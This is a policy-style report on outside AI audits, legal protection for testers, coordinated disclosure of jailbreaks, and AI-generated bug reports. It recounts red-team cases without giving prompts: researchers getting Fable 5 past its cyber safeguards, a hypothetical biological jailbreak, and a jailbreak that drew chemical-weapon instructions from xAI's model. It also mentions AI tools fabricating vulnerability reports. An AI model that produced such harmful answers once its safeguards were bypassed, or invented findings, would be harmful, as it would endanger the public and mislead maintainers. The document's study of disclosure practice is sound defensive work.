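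The Enron and Boeing cases show how conflicts of interest can corrupt a check, but they can't show how often this happens, because cases in which auditors stand up to a client rarely become well known.

A simple safeguard is to pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds. That removes the most direct incentive to distort the findings, but an auditor may still want to please the client to win next year's contract. In other fields, auditors may have to limit how much they earn from any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%. An auditor that served only leading AI companies would struggle to do that, so it would need other kinds of work.

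Someone else could pay the auditor. An insurer would want an accurate picture of the risk, but it may not care about losses above the policy's limit, and the theft of a dangerous model could do far more damage than that. Regulators could also collect a levy from AI companies into a fund that pays auditors. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. One clear advantage of the levy is that whoever runs the fund could also assign the auditors.

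### Choosing a lenient auditor

A company that picks its own auditors can privately hire several and publish only the most favorable report. Suppose a system has a serious flaw and each auditor has an independent 80% chance of reporting it. A company that hires one auditor will get a clean report 20% of the time. If it hires three, it will get at least one clean report about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Hiding the unfavorable reports would be much harder if companies had to disclose every audit they start, including those they abandon.

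Auditors may also go easy on a company they hope to join or have just left. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditing firm and a company it audits. But organizations dedicated to testing the safety of advanced AI probably employ only a few hundred people, and many experts in the field own shares in AI companies, so strict rules could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. They also cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

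Regularly rotating auditors brings in people with new habits and no friendships to protect. But AAL-3 calls for a lead auditor who stays for several years, because a newcomer needs a long time to understand a company well enough to notice what is missing. A reasonable compromise is to keep the lead auditor for a fixed term and change the specialist testers more often.

### The case against audits

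Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Staff time is probably a greater burden than the fee, since the engineers best able to explain a system to auditors are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing it. Smaller developers would have more reason to object to the fee.

Box-ticking is more worrying, because a company that knows exactly what auditors will measure can improve its results without becoming safer. Standards also take years to revise, while AI systems change within months. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A rigid standard could therefore keep a poor test in use.

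Outside testers of AI models often get only days or a few weeks, whereas aircraft certification takes months. If every new model had to wait months for an audit, useful products and some safety improvements would be delayed, and the findings could go out of date soon after release. Brundage and colleagues instead propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as management and security culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor smaller changes in between.

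Attackers could also target audit firms. If five AI companies use the same auditor, someone who breaks into that firm might learn the weaknesses of all five. Outsiders have reportedly already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor that evaluated models. An AI company can reduce this risk by making auditors work on its premises and leave their notes there, but an overseer who later wants to check the audit needs those notes. The best solution may be to seal the notes and store them at the AI company, where the overseer can read them but the company cannot change them.

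These objections apply most strongly to frequent, standardized audits of everything a company does, and less to an occasional deep review of how it protects its weights. Those protections change more slowly than the company's products, and a failure in them matters more.

### What the law requires

Most of the rules that now apply to advanced AI make companies describe their use of outside reviewers. Few make them hire any.

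| Rule | Does it require outside review? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Yes, of models, with exemptions | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | No, only disclosure | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, only disclosure | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, a yearly audit | Audits required from January 1, 2028 |

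The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with duties under the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign must have independent evaluators test their models, including after release, if they can find qualified ones. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists an exemption for models "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The duty to use outside evaluators covers a model's behavior, not the network that stores its weights. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

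The exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator could matter a good deal while evaluators are so scarce, because a company might search in good faith and still find none available.

New York's law relies on disclosure. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer must describe in detail its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how it secures unreleased model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false statements about any of this but doesn't require an outside auditor to check what the developer says.

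California's SB 53 is similar. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's published safety framework must cover the use of third parties. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, adds that reports on new models must describe third-party involvement.

New York's original RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement in the amended version, which brought the law closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's own policy working group had recommended third-party audits.

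Critics think disclosure is not enough. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could comply with California's law while announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks. Such an announcement would be embarrassing, so companies are more likely to make vague promises that are hard to test.

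Illinois requires an actual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. It includes several of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues want:

- neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other
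- payment may not depend on the results
- the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones
- the report must describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it

But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit provisions do not require a cooling-off period or rotation. They let the developer ban note-taking, which protects secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check.

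The Illinois audit tests whether a developer complies with the law and with its own published framework. That framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so auditors will have to examine the developer's infrastructure, but they don't have to try to break in.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Two laws signed in September 2026 set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition says that unregistered people and companies may not offer or conduct AI audits. As both sources describe them, the laws don't require developers to hire an auditor.

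The delay in Illinois, about a year and a half from the bill's passage according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, gives auditors time to prepare. Once a developer receives an audit report, it must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send that copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so officials may be unable to tell whether the developer removed a secret or just something embarrassing.

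## What protects testers, and who learns what they found?

Auditors who work under the Illinois law have the developer's permission. But many people who find flaws have no contract, and they can't be sure that the company or a prosecutor will see them as helpers. Testers who fear trouble may keep a flaw to themselves or post it anonymously, so the company loses its chance to fix it first. Even those who report a flaw may not know whom else they are allowed to warn.

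### Prosecution, lawsuits and lost accounts

The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, with no general exception for good intentions. In 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That removed much of the risk for people who test infrastructure. But it is only a prosecution policy, so a later administration could withdraw it. It also doesn't stop companies from suing, or state or foreign prosecutors from bringing cases.

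People who test a model's safeguards usually do it through an ordinary account, so they are less likely to break into anything. Their main problem is the terms of service they accepted, which often forbid reverse engineering, automated data collection or attempts to get harmful answers. A company can enforce these terms by closing the account.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes two cases. The Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts on its chatbot, so a research team ran only a small experiment on it. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned a researcher who had reported apparent plagiarism in its pictures. The researcher opened two more accounts and lost those too, along with the subscription fees, but still finished the study.

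Stanford University's AI institute HAI summarized a study of seven leading developers and concluded that companies often block safety research in these ways. A suspension does far less harm than a criminal charge, but it is much more likely and can end a project abruptly.

### The copyright exemption that testers didn't get

Copyright law matters to testers because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Good-faith security research has had one since 2015, according to *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* by Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne. Researchers and their allies, including HackerOne, asked for a wider exemption that would also cover testing AI for bias and harmful output, but the Librarian refused in October 2024.

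The reasons for the refusal were fairly good news for testers, because the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises the Librarian, thought they probably didn't need an exemption. A digital lock normally requires something like a password before it opens, but a model's guardrails let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. The Office also concluded that opening a new account after a ban does not break a lock. It worried that an exemption might imply that everyone without one was breaking the law.

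The Copyright Office found no specific example of research that Section 1201 had stopped. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) agreed with most of the Office's analysis but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as breaking a lock. The NTIA supported the exemption, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Justice Department also called for specific protections for AI research. The Copyright Office's opinion favors testers, but a court could still disagree with it.

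The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and the last replies are due on March 22, 2027. The Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

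### Promises not to sue

A company can remove much of the remaining risk with a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. How well this protects testers depends on the terms. Anthropic's security bounty protects people who act in good faith "in our sole determination," although Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if they follow its rules.

HackerOne, which hosts this bounty, recommends a stronger promise. It says a company should not be the only judge of good faith and should not withdraw protection after the fact. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice among security researchers. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel similarly suggest that a company should take legal action only if it has evidence that a researcher broke its rules of engagement.

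HackerOne's older safe harbor covers ordinary security research. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a second one for AI, because AI testing often doesn't fit the older rules. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts it promises to:

- exempt good-faith testers from terms of service that would get in their way
- neither sue them nor report them, even if they bypass the system's protections
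- make it known that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them

Testers lose this protection if they act in bad faith, for example by withholding a finding until the company pays or by copying the system to build a competitor. The statement covers only systems the company owns or controls. New HackerOne programs get the older safe harbor by default, but a company must opt in to the AI version, and adopting it does not expand the program's scope.

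### The pharmacist's jailbreak

Suppose a pharmacist with an ordinary Claude account finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards on biological weapons. The pharmacist tries it on six harmful questions to make sure it isn't a fluke, saves redacted copies of the answers and emails Anthropic.

The pharmacist was using a valid account, so a charge of unauthorized access would be hard to justify. If a prosecutor brought one anyway, it is unclear whether a harmful answer would count as a security flaw under the Justice Department's policy. Copyright law probably doesn't apply. The safe harbor in Anthropic's security bounty covers research that follows the bounty's policy. That policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, although it lists an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's model safety bounty is open only to people Anthropic has already accepted. The six test questions probably broke the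 terms of service.

The pharmacist is therefore unlikely to end up in court, but has no clear promise of protection from anyone and could lose the account. If the pharmacist tries the same prompt on another company's model to warn that company too, Anthropic can't authorize the test. The same gap exists for infrastructure. The Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI partly through a forum that another company hosts, and a promise from OpenAI would not have stopped that company from suing.

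### From private report to public notice

A finder who feels safe enough to report a flaw normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the owner privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. The delay protects users while engineers fix the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives the owner a reason to hurry.

Disclosure is harder when many companies use the same faulty software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. It receives a report, works out fixes with the affected companies, arranges an embargo among them and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, stress that under this system no single company owns the flaw or can suppress it indefinitely.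 Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments.

AI companies follow much of this practice for their infrastructure. OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep a flaw private while it works on a fix, then agrees with them on a timeline for publication. It gives some flaws a number in the public CVE catalog, which security teams use to track vulnerabilities, but generally only flaws in software it distributes, not those on its own servers. A serious flaw in the servers behind ChatGPT could therefore be found and fixed without appearing in the catalog. OpenAI's policy also excludes jailbreaks.

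Anthropic asks outsiders not to reveal a flaw in its systems until it gives them written permission. Its bounty policy refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline of its own for giving that permission. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it follows a published timeline, which it may extend if a repair is unusually complex and shortens if attackers are already using the flaw. It would be fairer for Anthropic to give outsiders a similar timeline when they report flaws in its systems.

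### What happened when the PHP flaws leaked

An embargo fails if one person talks too soon. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI tools to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. PHP's developers released the fixes on October 21. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

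By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported no mass attacks. The failed embargo seems to have caused more disruption than damage, but site owners had little way of knowing that beforehand. Even a rumor can help an attacker, because an AI tool can search for a flaw much more efficiently once someone knows which program to look at.

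The risk of a leak grows with the number of organizations that know about a flaw, just as it grows with the number of testers who have inside access. If 50 organizations each have a 1% chance of leaking a flaw before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. A coordinator has to weigh this risk against the harm of leaving some organizations unwarned.

A company that runs its own AI model can update it for every customer at once, whereas thousands of separate site owners had to install the PHP fix. The update doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

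### Why flaws in models are harder to coordinate

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many companies' models may need to warn a dozen organizations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms could take a day or more. The finder may not know whom to warn, because companies don't always announce when they build other developers' models into their products.

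The forms for reporting flaws have little in common. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI failures. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The people who receive reports said it was critical to know whether a finder had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google included this question on their forms.

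The end of an embargo is also harder to define for a model, because developers can rarely fix a jailbreak completely. A new classifier may stop it 99% of the time, and someone may get around the classifier a week later by changing a few words. An embargo that lasts until the jailbreak is completely fixed may never end. A sensible agreement would set a success rate at which the jailbreak counts as fixed, and a date after which the finder may publish something even if the developer hasn't reached that rate.

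Google has argued that problems with a model's content need long-term work and don't suit disclosure programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. When they tried the reporting buttons that Google prefers, they got no acknowledgment, had no way to follow up, and found nowhere to describe the method behind a harmful answer.

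### One report for everyone

Longpre and 33 coauthors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025). As Longpre and Appel summarize it, people who find flaws would fill in a standard report stating which system they tested, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then send the report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, from the model's developer to the makers of apps that use it. The center would decide how long to keep sensitive flaws from the public, handle requests for more time and eventually inform the public.

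FLARE-AI, which some of the same researchers released on July 1, 2026, is a working demonstration of the reporting part. It works like this:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it does involve such material, the tool refers the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime.
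3. Otherwise the finder completes six required fields and as many as 30 in all, depending on the earlier answers.
4. The tool turns the answers into a report that other organizations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it.
5. The finder downloads the report and chooses the recipients.

FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so someone who broke into it would not find a list of unrepaired flaws. That is a good design, but a reporting form can't do the harder parts of the proposed center's work, such as negotiating an embargo, following up with a company that ignores a report or deciding whether a fix is good enough.

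There is little evidence so far that people are using the tool. The developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and security researchers used early versions to file reports about real flaws they had already found. Those sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the developers corrected. They have not measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Zhu and colleagues explained that at launch it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome its link to CERT/CC but note that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

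### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline because of a disagreement about one jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong cybersecurity safeguards and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

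The US government learned of Amazon's report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

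Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

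Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the flaw minor, and its account doesn't include the government's reasoning. But if its comparison with other models is right, the suspension did little to keep those abilities from attackers, who could have used another model. Companies also have a reason to be nervous about sharing jailbreak reports with governments, since this report led to a shutdown within three days of the model's release.

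### Putting a number on a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that developers and officials had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was, whereas ordinary software flaws have had a shared scoring system for years. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times worse than the one before.

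The score adds up four ratings:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks the same technique helps with
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, whatever its other ratings. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but it would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the code from Amazon's jailbreak also adds no capability, and the finding would probably be CJS-0.

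Anyone who scores a jailbreak can affect the result by choosing which other models to use for comparison. The discoverability rating gives the maximum score to a technique that is already public and can give zero to one that a trusted finder keeps secret. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also lets a company rate a flaw lower because its finder agreed to stay quiet. One useful protection against wishful scoring is that the draft lets reviewers raise the final level above the calculated one but not lower it.

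Anthropic also opened a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for other kinds of jailbreak. They suspect that Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because of government pressure, not because they are less dangerous than biological ones.

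### The dispute over NDAs

By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their bounties for biological jailbreaks to sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms as barring participants from revealing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones," without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company sets an end date for confidentiality.

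Barton-Cooper and Gleave object first that these terms silence testers permanently. The public can learn how often safeguards fail, and how quickly companies repair them, only from the companies. The terms also deter some capable people. One commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, with a close interest in the subject, wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask."

The NDAs may also stop a finder from warning other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the wording leaves this unclear, and that uncertainty is enough to deter a careful person. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other organizations, and its responsible disclosure policy asks finders to notify each affected company. Its biological bounty should be just as clear, since a jailbreak is more likely than a server error to work on a competitor's product.

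Their remaining complaint is that the company decides how severe a jailbreak is, often by criteria that testers can't see. The company wants to announce that its model withstood outside attack, so it has a reason to mark findings down. A tester who disagrees can't appeal or publish the evidence. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that companies have graded unfairly.

Testers who refuse an NDA have few alternatives. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. Having too few staff to handle reports would explain the lack of response equally well.

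People outside the bounties have some ways to report a biological jailbreak, so the claim that they have none goes too far. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information on biological threats, and its security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. These routes lack a clear promise of legal protection, a published grading standard and a date after which the finder may discuss the finding publicly.

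The case for secrecy is nevertheless strong. Someone who publishes a working biological jailbreak before the company blocks it could help a person trying to make a weapon, and a later fix can't remove instructions that person has already obtained. Publication may be dangerous even after a fix, because the technique might work again with a small change or still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early disclosure is a serious risk.

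But this argument justifies hiding only the prompts and the harmful answers, not the fact that a safeguard failed, how badly it failed, or how long the repair took. Anthropic has published the number of high-risk flaws and universal jailbreaks found in its bounty without showing attackers how to reproduce them. At present, though, the company alone decides when to publish such figures, and it has more reason to do so when they are flattering.

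### Between silence and publication

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own proposals keep some of the secrecy. In effect, they set different rules for different kinds of information.

| Information | Other affected developers | Governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and harmful answers | Yes, in confidence | Yes, where needed | No |
| A general account of the flaw | Yes | Yes | After a fix or a set period |
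| Number and severity of flaws, and time to fix | Yes | Yes | In regular totals |

A limited embargo looks like the easiest of these changes to defend. The finder would wait until the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, then publish a general account without the prompts. Even a general account can reveal too much if it names the kind of trick that worked, so someone with relevant expertise should review it before publication. The company could ask for specific cuts but should not be able to block publication.

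The exception for other developers is also worth having. Each additional company raises the risk of a leak, but a company that doesn't know about a jailbreak can't block it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

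Exceptions for governments are harder to design. A government may need to know about a dangerous flaw to prepare for an attack, and Anthropic has promised to notify American officials of significant jailbreaks. But after the Fable 5 suspension, a company may worry that officials will overreact to a minor finding. An agreed severity scale would help, as would a rule that the company's own assessment must accompany the report.

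Published grading criteria would let testers judge whether a company had treated them fairly. But in biology, criteria detailed enough for an expert to apply might reveal to an attacker which knowledge matters most. A company could publish the general levels and show the details only to accepted testers and independent reviewers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let a tester appeal to an outside expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published totals. Appeals could take up a lot of experts' time, since research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. It might be sensible to limit appeals to disputes over the highest grades.

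Their most ambitious proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent body that would handle jailbreaks the way CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. It would check who submitters are, grade their reports by one standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the AI companies supply, and release figures for each model.

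A clearinghouse would spare finders from filling out repeated forms and take grading away from the company whose product failed. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target for spies. FLARE-AI avoids that danger by storing nothing. If AI companies funded the clearinghouse voluntarily, it could face the same pressure as an auditor who depends on a client's fees, so a fixed levy would be safer.

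The clearinghouse would also need the right to end an embargo without the developer's consent. Otherwise the developer could keep asking for more time to perfect a fix, and the finder would be no freer to speak than under an NDA.

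## Does automated bug-finding make outside human testers unnecessary?

Every system for disclosing flaws depends on someone having time to read the reports, and AI tools have made that less certain. With these tools, almost anyone can search a program for flaws with little effort, and can just as easily write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Most of the published evidence concerns ordinary software. The most detailed comes from curl, a free program for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones and cars.

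### From false reports to real ones

Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty described real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted flaws that AI models had made up. In his *Daniel's week* email of December 20, 2025, Stenberg counted 12 HackerOne reports in one week, none confirmed.

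According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some bug reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. On January 31, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Its bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

The reports then got much better. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI use, but most were now accurate. In an informal poll, people from Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change. Later that spring, curl was getting more than one report a day, about double the 2025 rate. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026, nearly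 as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

Better AI models are probably the main reason for the improvement, since so many projects noticed it at about the same time. Ending the payments may also have helped by removing the reward for guessing. But payments alone don't cause a surge in reports, since Ruby, Node and Rails had paid for them throughout 2025 without a meaningful increase.

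Some programs still receive many false reports. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program, which paid between $100 and $31,337. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). A company that pays for reports therefore has to set aside engineers' time for checking false ones as well as for fixing real bugs.

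### How the programs responded

Google had already tried a milder remedy in March, when it began to require stronger proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). According to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026), some reports gave a made-up way to trigger the flaw, and others identified a genuine coding mistake in a part of the program that never runs. The new rules evidently weren't enough. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the way its open-source software is built and delivered, and plans an update in early 2027.

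Google still pays bug bounties. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the company raised some Android rewards, cut some Chrome rewards, and expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, which was a record year. Google now prefers short reports with little more than a working demonstration.

GitHub, which hosts software projects for more than 180 million developers, divided its researchers into two groups. In May, it began requiring a working proof of concept and rewarding minor findings with branded merchandise instead of cash. It welcomes AI tools as long as the researcher checks their output. On July 27, it cut public rewards and opened a permanent invitation-only program, as GitHub (2026) had announced earlier that month.

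| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Before GitHub cut its public bounties, it paid anyone who found a critical flaw at least $20,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A researcher now qualifies for the higher VIP rates by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity, four medium or seven low ones. Newcomers may submit up to four reports before they need a good record on HackerOne.

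Beginners can still take part under this arrangement, but a newcomer who finds a critical flaw earns a third of what an invited researcher would get for it. Google's experience with higher rewards suggests that experienced researchers will respond well to the new rates. GitHub could still lose skilled people from other fields who have only one good find to report.

After unchecked AI findings filled its review queue, Apple limited how many open reports a researcher may have. In *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, Ticong (2026) notes the concern that credible reports could be delayed.

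### An invented triage budget

Suppose a program receives 20 reports of real flaws and 80 false reports a month, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to check each report. Checking then costs $20,000 a month, or $1,000 for each real flaw. If false reports rise to 380 a month, the share of reports that are valid falls from 20% to 5%, and each real flaw costs $4,000 to identify. The cost per real flaw is the cost of checking one report divided by the valid share, so at 1% it would be $20,000.

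The next table applies three possible rules to the month with 380 false reports. All the effects are invented. The entry fee deters 75% of false reports and 20% of real ones. The reputation threshold stops 60% of false reports and 10% of real ones. Requiring proof stops 50% of false reports and 5% of real ones, and also cuts the time to check a report from two hours to 30 minutes.

| Rule | False reports | Real flaws | Cost to check one report | Cost per real flaw |
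|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 20 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Entry fee | 95 | 16 | $200 | about $1,390 |
| Reputation threshold | 152 | 18 | $200 | about $1,890 |
| Required proof | 190 | 19 | $50 | $550 |

Requiring proof works best here mainly because it speeds up checking. Even if the requirement deterred nobody, the cost would return to $1,000 per real flaw. A demonstration no longer shows that the reporter worked hard, since AI tools can often write one after a prompt or two. But it is still difficult to produce a working demonstration of a flaw that doesn't exist.

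With the entry fee, the program saves $57,800 a month but misses four real flaws, so the fee makes sense only if a missed flaw costs less than about $14,450 on average. That might be true of a small web service, but the fee would be a poor choice for the systems around an AI company's model weights. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl partly because it would turn away some people with real findings, and partly because international payments and refunds would create extra work.

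### What people still add

AI tools now find serious flaws as well as trivial ones. On September 15, 2026, an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner for open-source software reported what Stenberg called one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. The flaw let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it, though only under conditions that an attacker would struggle to meet. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks.

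In November curl received 45 more vulnerability reports from the scanner. Stenberg reported that the team confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 pointed to something worth fixing. Three others were not bugs, and the last was wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner was good at finding odd behavior but often wrong about whether it affected security. Stenberg adds that human reporters often make the same mistake.

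People with AI tools do not always produce a higher share of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026 describes an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits who spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and found 22 issues. The curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The result can't be fairly compared with that of Anthropic's scanner, because the two searches took place months apart and curl changed its standards in between. A fair test of unaided people on curl would now be hard to arrange because, according to Stenberg, all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI.

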